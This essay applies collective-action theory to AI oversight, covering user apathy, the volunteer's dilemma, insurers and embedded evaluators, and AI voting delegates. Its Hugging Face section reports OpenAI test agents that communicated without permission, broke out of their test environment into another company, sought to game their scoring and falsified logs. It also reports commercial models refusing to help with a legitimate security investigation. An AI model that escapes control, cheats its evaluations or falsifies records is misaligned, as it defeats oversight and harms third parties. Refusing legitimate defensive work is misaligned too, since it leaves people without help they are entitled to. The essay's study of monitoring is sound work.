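Shareholders can vote directors out, though they rarely do. Users of AI products have no such right, and Facebook's experience suggests that few would use it. Facebook once let its users vote on policy changes and promised to follow the result if 30 percent took part. In December 2012, when it had about a billion users, it asked them whether to abolish these votes. About 669,000 people voted, less than 0.1 percent of users, and 88 percent of them opposed abolition. The threshold was roughly 300 million, so Facebook went ahead. By comparison, retail investors vote 28 percent of their shares.

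Users and citizens also have no equivalent of the share price, since an AI subscription costs the same whether or not the developer supervises its AI agents carefully. Some AI developers have listed shares, but their price reflects harm to strangers only if investors expect customers, courts or regulators to respond.

Directors owe shareholders a duty of loyalty that a court can enforce, whereas an AI developer owes its customers what the contract and consumer law require, and owes strangers only what general law requires. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters, says that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic conceded to the Australian parliament that reporting incidents like OpenAI's breach is currently voluntary. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that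 it is unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law.

Shareholders also agree on more than users and citizens do. Most want their company to be worth more, even if they disagree about how. A user who wants figures on medical spending may be pleased when an AI agent gets round a website's refusal, while the website's owner is not. AI companies want Australia to relax copyright law so that they can train models on books and music, which might give users better products but harm artists. A campaign that succeeds for one group can therefore harm another, and calling the result a public good hides the disagreement.

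A company's owners bear its losses in proportion to their shares, but the harm from AI can fall heavily on a few people or lightly on everyone. Musicians whose recordings train a model may lose much of their income, and their industry already has associations that can speak for them. Like Olson's small group or a blockholder, they have a strong reason to act, while nobody has a comparable reason to act against a risk that everyone shares equally.

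### Do people pay attention?

Many people are uneasy about AI. In an August survey reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity, before they knew of the Medicare breach. In the United States, half the adults in a June 2025 Pew survey were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Gallup found that year that 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27 percent, according to Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026).

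Voters can be concerned about AI without making it a priority. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' concerns shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) tracks how many Americans call each of 13 long-running problems "a very big problem", and AI is not among them. Money in politics came first in April, at 74 percent, and healthcare costs were at 73 percent. The share who said the same of unemployment rose from 25 to 36 percent in just over a year. AI may have contributed to that rise, but the figures cannot show how much. Legislators therefore risk little by ignoring voters' views on AI, as long as voters choose between candidates on other grounds.

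Very few people take part in public consultations. The White House received about 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, or one for every 34,000 Americans. A British consultation on AI and copyright drew about 11,500 responses, a much higher rate per person. Only 3 percent backed the government's preferred plan, which would have let AI developers train on published work unless its owner objected, and the government dropped that preference in March 2026. People whose income was at stake had a reason to respond that most citizens lacked.

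AI companies and their investors have far more reason to spend money on politics than users and citizens do. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed about $65 million to state elections in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million.

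The public could match Leading the Future's $125 million with 37 cents from each American, but collecting each contribution would cost more than 37 cents. The best-known donation to the other side came from another AI company, Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This gives voters who want such rules a well-funded ally, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what the rules require of its rivals.

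### What has happened when users protested?

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users who had grown attached to one of them, GPT-4o, protested online, and within about a day the company promised to restore it for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was several hundred thousand people, and about 20,000 signed a petition to keep it. These users had a strong personal reason to protest because they wanted a product back, and most of them did not need to learn anything about the company's conduct.

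Two weeks later, users protested over OpenAI's conduct. On February 27, 2026, the company agreed to supply its models for classified work at the US Department of Defense, hours after the government had broken with Anthropic over limits on such use. Uninstalls of the ChatGPT app in the United States roughly quadrupled the next day, according to the data firm Sensor Tower, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. Organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million participants, including people who had only made a pledge or shared the campaign.

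OpenAI amended the agreement within days to say that the government would not intentionally use its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, but the contract stayed in place. OpenAI's employees and many outside critics had also objected, so nobody can tell how much the departures contributed. The organisers' figure, if right, was about 0.2 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The protest worked better than would be expected from a single user's incentives, probably because switching took minutes, a rival offered a similar product, and leaving let people express disapproval. None of these factors helps people whose data is held on a government server.

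### When does a scattered public win?

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave a strong reason to doubt that dispersed groups must lose. Under Olson's theory, a law that costs a few companies a lot and helps everyone a little should rarely pass. Yet the United States adopted many such laws in the 1960s and 1970s, including rules on car safety and clean air. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, in which someone takes up the cause of unorganised people, often after a scandal, and makes opposition embarrassing.

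Ralph Nader did this for car safety. After he published a book on dangerous cars in 1965, General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in March 1966. Congress passed a safety law within six months. Motorists had done almost nothing, while Nader became famous and senators won credit with voters.

The organiser in such a case does not need a large share of the public's gain, because fame, votes or readers reward the organiser separately. This reward grows with the size of the public, whereas each member's share of a divided benefit shrinks. A large, apathetic group can therefore be more attractive to a journalist or legislator than a small one.

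Wins of this kind have already occurred in AI policy. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, although large technology companies had supported the ban. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes how the Australian government's December 2025 plan abandoned the mandatory guardrails it had earlier proposed for high-risk AI. On November 10, 2026, after the Medicare breach, the prime minister reversed course and announced a new regulator that is to enforce safety standards with financial penalties. AI developers will also have to report serious incidents quickly.

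Ordinary Australians did not have to organise to get the government to plan a mandatory reporting law. The prime minister, a parliamentary committee, the reporters who obtained OpenAI's email and the senator who asked for the documents all did work that their jobs rewarded. But they started only after OpenAI had reported itself. The breach also involved Medicare, which Australians value highly, whereas the 17,000 posts on the German wiki led to no comparable law. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting, so the government did not have to defeat determined opponents. It still has to write the law, which it plans to put to parliament in 2027, and the companies will have more reason than most voters to follow the details.

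### Can insiders act for everyone else?

Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The letter warns that AI may soon speed up its own development faster than people can understand or control the results, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that development. Published counts range from 1,171 to 1,224 signatures, and the signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

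Olson's theory explains why these people could act when users did not. They had already learned about the subject at work, so they needed almost no extra effort to inform themselves. Colleagues could see who had signed, and each signature made the next one less risky. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it creates "common knowledge", meaning that people who fear the same danger now know that the others fear it too.

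The letter also describes a collective action problem among the companies. Each faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone, just as Olson's wheat farmer will not cut his crop alone. The signatories' warning deserves weight because many of them would profit from faster progress. But many also help to run the leading companies, which a slowdown imposed on the whole industry might protect from challengers.

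Signing also required little. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes the letter's wide support partly to its wording, which asks for preparation rather than an immediate change of pace. The Decoder quotes one signatory who hopes the tools will not become excessive, and another who thinks pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to panic. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, so their employees were hardly defying them by signing it.

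The letter is therefore good evidence of what informed people fear, but weaker evidence that they will monitor their employers for the public. It does not mention telling outsiders when an AI agent has harmed them. The letter appeared more than five weeks after the Medicare intrusion, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the intrusion for another six weeks.

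## When millions share one AI model, does anyone check it?

Sometimes a developer needs only one good report to fix a fault in an AI product, but someone has to write it. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) analysed groups in which one member's sacrifice provides a public good, and everyone loses if nobody makes it.

Suppose a fault in a booking assistant will cost each user $10 unless somebody reports it, and a report takes $1 worth of time. In Olson's large group, a member does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but here a user's best choice depends on the other users. If nobody else will report the fault, she gains $9 by reporting it, and if somebody else will, she saves $1 by staying silent. The group does best if exactly one person reports, but strangers have no way to agree on who that will be.

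If all N users report with the same probability, each stays silent with some probability q. A user who reports gets U − K for certain. One who stays silent gets U unless all N − 1 others are silent too, which gives her U × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average. She is indifferent when the two payoffs are equal, so q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody reports is then (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). The table uses U = $10 for the fault and K = $1 for the report.

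| Users | Chance that a given user reports | Expected number of reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 2.1 | 3% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |
| 1 million | 1 in 434,000 | 2.3 | 10% |

Each user becomes far less likely to report as the group grows, but the chance that nobody reports never rises above K/U, here 10 percent. With a million users, that chance means an average loss of $1 million, which one user could have prevented with a dollar's worth of time. In laboratory experiments, people volunteer less often in larger groups, but larger groups have not failed more often, probably because a few people volunteer however likely others are to do so.

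Diekmann (1993) extended the game to people with unequal costs. Suppose a report costs an expert $1 and a novice $5. By the same reasoning, the expert reports half the time and the novice 90% of the time, because each must report just often enough to leave the other indifferent between reporting and staying silent. In his experiments, however, people with lower costs volunteered more.

### Faults that a single volunteer cannot fix

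The mild result requires K to be smaller than U. Suppose the fault costs each of 100 million users 20 cents (U) and a useful report takes ten minutes, or $5 at $30 an hour (K). The users are then a latent group in Olson's sense. Together they lose $20 million, but none of them gains by reporting, even if they are certain that nobody else will.

A developer that receives thousands of complaints may act only when many people describe the same problem. If it waits for 1,000 reports of the $10 fault, one user's report matters only if exactly 999 others report. The chance of that is at most 1.3 percent, so the user would spend $1 on reporting for an expected gain of 13 cents or less. With these figures, users who cannot coordinate have no reason to report once the developer needs more than 16 reports. If the fault cost each of them $100, the limit would be about 1,600. *Cooperation as a volunteer's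 dilemma and the strategy of conflict* similarly concludes that a group that needs a certain number of volunteers is more likely to succeed when failure would do more damage. A fault that costs each user a lot therefore has a better chance of being fixed than one that costs the same in total but less per user.

Some faults are invisible to any single user. Suppose several employers screen applications with one AI model, which wrongly rejects 12 percent of qualified women and 10 percent of qualified men. A rejected woman cannot tell whether the model treated her unfairly. A four-in-five chance of detecting the difference would require records of about 3,800 decisions on each sex, which an employer may have but an applicant does not.

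Sharing a model also concentrates its mistakes. If five employers each wrongly reject one qualified applicant in ten, and their errors are independent, a qualified person who applies to all five has a one-in-100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five use the same model and it judges her the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. The employers make as many mistakes as before, but the same people now suffer all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that employers who share an algorithm can hire worse people overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. Buying from different developers helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent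 of the time.

### A flattering chatbot and an insecure server

The advantage of a shared model is that one correction fixes it for everyone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

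This fault was easy to catch because anyone could see it in a single conversation. Posting an example online took a minute and could amuse other people, so those who complained got a private reward as well as a share in the public good.

Users had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened another signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. A person who rates a conversation considers whether she enjoyed it, and may not notice that it has made her angrier with her sister. If the flattery had been milder, users might have liked the model and OpenAI might have kept it.

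The Heartbleed flaw lasted about two years. In March 2012 the maintainers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts internet traffic, released a version with a mistake that exposed passwords and encryption keys on the servers that used it. Teams at Google and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently in 2014. By then about half a million secure web servers, or 17 percent of the total, had the flaw.

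Anyone could have read OpenSSL's code for free, but finding the mistake took an expert's time, and visitors to a website saw nothing wrong. Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, while the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Each company could have paid for a review but left it to the others. Weeks after the discovery, a group of them pledged $3.9 million over three years to support software of this kind.

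### Can reporting be made cheaper?

An AI agent may ask its user's permission before taking certain steps, which gives her a chance to stop a mistake. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of these requests. In a separate analysis, it found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent.

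The 93 percent figure does not show how many people read what they approved, and most of the requests were probably harmless. But someone who has approved a hundred requests without trouble has little reason to read the next one closely. Experienced users interrupted the AI agent more often than beginners, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. As they gain experience, users may switch from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble.

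An interruption protects only the person who makes it. To help other users she must also tell someone who can fix the fault. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed ways to make this easier in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025):

- a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems;
- disclosure programmes at AI developers, with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith;
- a shared centre that passes each report to everyone it concerns.

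The form and the legal protection lower K. The centre would help with faults that need many reports, because it could recognise that forty complaints to five developers describe the same flaw. It would also make each report more valuable, since a flaw in one company's model often affects others. None of these measures would help with a fault that no user can see, and somebody would have to pay the centre's staff to separate useful reports from useless ones.

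Volunteers have also looked for faults. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website* reports that two researchers found the posts on the German wiki, described in the previous section, while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. Within hours of their report, an independent researcher had given its data to his own AI agent and was finding more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He and other volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki.

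As Oliver and Marwell would expect, a large public included a few people willing to do the work for everyone. But they could see only what the AI agents had left in public. Much of what they found has not been independently confirmed, and they could not link most of the new sites to any company.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

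| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an AI agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July 5 incident do not know how significant this is |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's on-call staff to suspicious activity | They decide not to stop the test |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team investigates an outage that AI agents caused | It repairs the system, and testing resumes |
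| By July 16 | Hugging Face detects the break-in | It shuts the intruders out, informs law enforcement and tells the public |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its AI agents to the break-in | It tells Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

Several groups at OpenAI each had part of the evidence, and apparently nobody was responsible for combining it. Hugging Face had the strongest reason to look, since the intruders were on its own servers. Hugging Face's AI system for screening security records raised the alarm, and other AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial AI models had refused to help because the evidence looked like an attack, so the company used a freely available model on its own machines.

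Hugging Face did not know whose AI agents had attacked it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face could stop the attack, but it could not trace it without OpenAI's records.

OpenAI then let three outsiders examine what the AI agents had done, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They counted roughly 1,200 AI agents that had communicated without permission, about 700 of which joined the attack.

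The outsiders concluded that the AI agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them so they could cheat. OpenAI's summary emphasizes the search for answers more, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with scoring. The outsiders found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the activity records they examined. The falsifications they noticed were small trials, but later investigators will have to rely on such records.

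The review had serious limits:

- **Scope.** OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions. These left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its own investigation was sound.
- **Access.** The reviewers could not question the main model involved and depended on OpenAI for data. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, after gaps in the first data sets became clear.
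- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The reviewers say that, apart from deletions they mark in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.
- **Analysis.** They used about $400,000 worth of AI computing, which OpenAI supplied, to read records too long for three people.

The AI model that did this reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also supplied about 5 percent of the attackers. The reviewers found that it often adopted the point of view of the AI agent whose records it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They judged that they could not have done the work in the time available without it. A different model might have reduced the risk of shared errors, but the reviewers' free credits were for this one.

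### Who pays the specialists, and what may they see?

Few members of the public could have spent six days inside OpenAI or $400,000 on analysis. If anyone checks for faults of this kind, it will be a concentrated monitor. The table compares the main candidates.

| Monitor | Who pays | What it may see | Whom it has to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large business customer | The customer | Its own use of the model, and whatever its contract allows | Nobody, unless the contract requires it |
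| Insurer | Policyholders | What the policyholder discloses or lets it test | Nobody outside the policy |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | The government it belongs to |
| METR, inside Anthropic | METR | Much of what an employee can see | The public, by agreement rather than law |
| Accenture, inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | No settled standard |

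A large customer can spot patterns that its own customers cannot. If a bank puts 10 million conversations a year through a model, and one in 100 goes wrong and costs it $5, it loses $500,000 a year, enough to pay for testers. Everybody benefits if the bank gets the developer to fix the model, but only the bank benefits if it builds its own filter. Like a controlling shareholder, the bank can also profit from a fault that harms others, so it has little reason to report, for example, that the model talks people out of refunds they are owed.

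Insurers pay when things go wrong, so they have a reason to check first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, has firms' AI agents tested against a standard before it insures them. But spreading risk across many customers works less well when they share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If the claims are independent, it pays three or fewer in 98 years out of 100. If all the firms use one model that fails everywhere at once, it pays $1 billion in one year out of 1,000 and nothing in the others. The average annual bill is the same, but few insurers could pay $1 billion at once. Insurers can also decline to cover the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

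The UK AI Security Institute, which has no customers to please, tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release. But it relies on developers' consent, so it might lose access if it embarrassed them too often.

Outside tests have traditionally covered a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants evaluators inside the developer with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming such an evaluator, but OpenAI's own timeline supports the argument by placing the first warning signs during training.

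*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had begun receiving access of this kind and that METR will publish its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face about a role as an evaluator.

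Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the developer they assess and should not depend on it financially. Its arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, fits that aim less well. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have published an open letter against such commercial ties. If a firm earns $5 million for an evaluation and $50 million from its other work with the same developer, a harsh report might cost it ten times the evaluation fee. A nonprofit that uses its own money avoids this conflict, but it must find donors, and each donor has the usual reason to let the others pay.

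OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

State law may eventually make some of this compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which accepts reports from the public too. Illinois law goes further by providing for outside audits. The usefulness of these audits will depend largely on who chooses the auditor. In listed American companies, a committee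 of independent directors hires the auditor so that chief executives don't choose their own monitors.

Even an evaluator who works inside the company depends on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, each of them now has more to lose by reporting a fault, while the benefit still goes to everyone.

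## Can AI delegates vote and keep watch for people who will not?

Evaluators such as METR watch AI developers on everyone's behalf, whereas an AI delegate would act for one person by voting, reading disclosures or complaining. In the voting calculation, a delegate lowers only c, a small shareholder's cost of learning about a question and voting on it. The owner of 100 shares in the $50 billion company still has about a one in 1.5 million chance of deciding the vote, and her vote is still worth a seventy-fifth of a cent.

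Suppose an AI model can read a hundred-page proxy statement for 8 cents, which is 600 times the value of the investor's vote. If 100,000 investors share one reading, the cost per person is almost nothing, but each of them must still tell the delegate what she wants. If this takes ten minutes of her time, worth $5, the delegate must cast 37,500 votes for her before she recovers that amount. Only someone who enjoys taking part would bother, and low enrolment in existing voting programmes suggests that few people will, unless a broker or employer sets up the delegate for them.

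Delegates could matter more by making other people's campaigns cheaper. In the company whose chief executive buys supplies from his brother, a challenger would spend most of the $2 million persuading a million owners. If the owners' delegates read her evidence as soon as she publishes it, the campaign might cost $20,000. She would then need just over 0.1 percent of the shares to profit from the campaign, instead of just over 10 percent.

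### Learning how an investor would vote

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, set out a design for people who own shares through a fund. Landemore, who helped to propose the investor assembly, is one of the five authors. The design works as follows:

1. The fund asks each investor about her background and her views, partly in open questions that bring out her reasons, and asks again from time to time.
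2. For each proposal, a language model estimates the probability that she would support it. One model can do this for everybody by reading each investor's answers. The fund can also train the model further on investors' past decisions, but if those all concerned the environment, it may do badly on other subjects.
3. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's share of the fund and adds up the results.
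4. The fund splits its votes in that proportion or casts them all for the majority side.
5. The delegate tells the investor how it voted and why, and she can correct it.

The fund must also choose whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up. The table shows a fund with three investors.

| Share of the fund | Probability of support | Support without rounding | Support after rounding |
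|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 36% | 40% |
| 35% | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Total | | 60% | 40% |

Rounding reverses the result here. If the probabilities are accurate, adding them without rounding gives the better estimate, because it counts the fairly high chance that each doubtful investor would have said yes.

Fulay and colleagues hope that delegates will eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had time to study the question. If the prediction differs from what she says she wants, it is hard to tell whether the delegate has corrected her mistake or made one of its own. She can correct the delegate only if she reads its explanations, which brings back some of the work it was supposed to remove.

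### How well do language models predict one person's choices?

The closest test concerned political proposals. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77 percent of the time and three others about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

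The six models were given only a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, not the volunteer's other choices. In 21 of 24 comparisons, they still beat a rule that assumes left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always pick Bolsonaro's. All the models dated from 2023 or 2024, so newer ones may do better.

They were all more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without one. Unequal accuracy can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose 40 percent of investors support a proposal and 60 percent oppose it. If delegates are right 77 percent of the time for both groups, they report about 45 percent support, and the proposal fails. If they are still right 77 percent of the time for supporters but only 60 percent of the time for opponents, they report about 55 percent support,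 and it passes.

It is less clear whether models learn anything about the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes an earlier study of 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions each. AI copies of these people predicted their answers with about 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. But *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that copies built from detailed personal data scored 74.8 percent, while copies built only from demographic facts scored 74.6 percent. The measure gives credit for near misses, so random answers scored 62.9 percent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models' predictions of personality scores mostly stay close to the population average, though GPT-4 is a partial exception.

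If demographic facts explain most of a delegate's accuracy, a fund can learn nearly as much from a small poll. Gudiño-Rosero found that adding model predictions to the choices of 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, raised the match with the whole group's preferences from an R² of roughly 0.30 to 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. That is useful to a fund manager, but it doesn't give each investor her own representative.

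None of these tests involved shareholders voting on company proposals. Fulay and colleagues suggest collecting investors' votes on existing proposals and comparing them with the models' predictions. A fund could also pay a sample of investors to study some proposals before voting, to test whether a delegate can predict their considered opinions.

Research on AI and company votes has so far dealt with recommendations and vote totals. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) gave a model the guidelines of the proxy adviser ISS. The model matched ISS's recommendations on 75 percent of shareholder proposals and predicted shareholder support better than those recommendations did. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) trained a model on the estimated effect of votes on company value and reports that the model beats both leading proxy advisers by a wide margin. The study treats this result as a benchmark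 because some shareholders also care about things besides company value.

### What do investors use already?

Large institutions are the investors furthest along in using AI for voting. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business adopted Proxy IQ, a tool that manages votes and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*. Portfolio managers use the tool's data to guide their votes, so people still make the decisions, according to The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*. Wells Fargo dropped the proxy adviser ISS the same month, saying it wanted to "take more direct responsibility" for its votes, according to Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026). Mondaq reports that the bank's new internal platform runs on technology from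 Broadridge, so it still depends on an outside supplier.

Lowering the cost of studying ballots helps a fund manager far more than it helps an individual. If AI cut that cost from $5,000 to $50 per ballot, a manager with holdings in 4,000 companies would pay $200,000 a year instead of $20 million. An index fund manager who gains $40,000 a year in fees from a better result in one major vote might pay that. Daly, the SEC official who criticised proxy advisers, has encouraged this use of AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026) reproduces a speech in which he imagines an AI agent assessing hundreds of proxy statements "pretty much, for free", though he said people must review its output. The adviser Glass Lewis calls fully automated voting services unproven and wants analysts and AI to work together, a view that also suits its business.

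Small investors have fewer options. The standing instructions that companies offer follow fixed rules and do not adapt to an investor's preferences. An investor can also ask an ordinary chatbot how to vote. Kekst CNC, a communications consultancy, asked four language models about nearly 50 recent proxy fights. According to *Proxy Voting* (2026), the models recommended the activist's candidates in 45 percent of cases and the company's in 37 percent, while the two main proxy advisers backed the company in about 55 percent. More than half of the models' answers cited the proxy advisers' recommendations as decisive, so an investor who consults a chatbot may partly be getting the advisers' advice secondhand.

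### AI voters in online organisations

AI systems can vote more easily in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online group where members vote with digital tokens and software carries out the result. DAO members are at least as passive as small shareholders. *Vote Delegation and Misbehavior* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider, 2021) reports average turnout of 4.5 percent in votes on upgrades to the Ethereum network, and as little as 0.12 percent in some other networks.

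*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. The AI read each proposal, the members' discussion and the votes so far, then chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the final result in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter. Hiding the discussion and the votes so far lowered its match rate by less than one percentage point.

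Most of these votes were one-sided, with the winning option getting 94 percent of the votes on average. In 156 contested votes, where the winner had at most 60 percent, the AI voter matched the result only 54 percent of the time. It was therefore least reliable where an extra vote might matter. Matching the majority is also a poor test of a delegate, since a member who disagrees with the majority needs a delegate that votes against it. The experiment was a simulation with a single small model, and the AI voter did not represent any particular member.

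Members of the Arbitrum DAO have proposed personal AI voters. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes Ailve DAO, an attempt to have an AI agent handle all proposals, cast votes and pay out funds. In the last stage of the design in *QOC DAO* (2025), the organisation accepts its AI agents' combined judgement without a human check. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that no current DAO limits the share of voting power that AI agents may hold.

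DAOs also show why inexpensive monitoring would be useful. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes how a proposal nearly took money from Indexed Finance's treasury because members were not paying attention. After one prominent member raised the alarm, many others voted against it at the last minute. A delegate that only alerted its owner to unusual proposals could raise the alarm without voting, but this would help only if the owner responded.

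Most DAOs let members delegate their votes to other members, but this can help hostile members win. In Gersbach and colleagues' model, hostile members always vote, honest members find voting a burden, and delegated votes go at random to people who vote. Delegation helps when there are few hostile members. When there is a moderate number, honest members would win an ordinary vote but lose with delegation, because too many of their delegated votes go to the hostile side. An AI delegate that follows its owner's instructions avoids this random transfer, unless a hostile member can influence it.

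### Delegates for users and consumers

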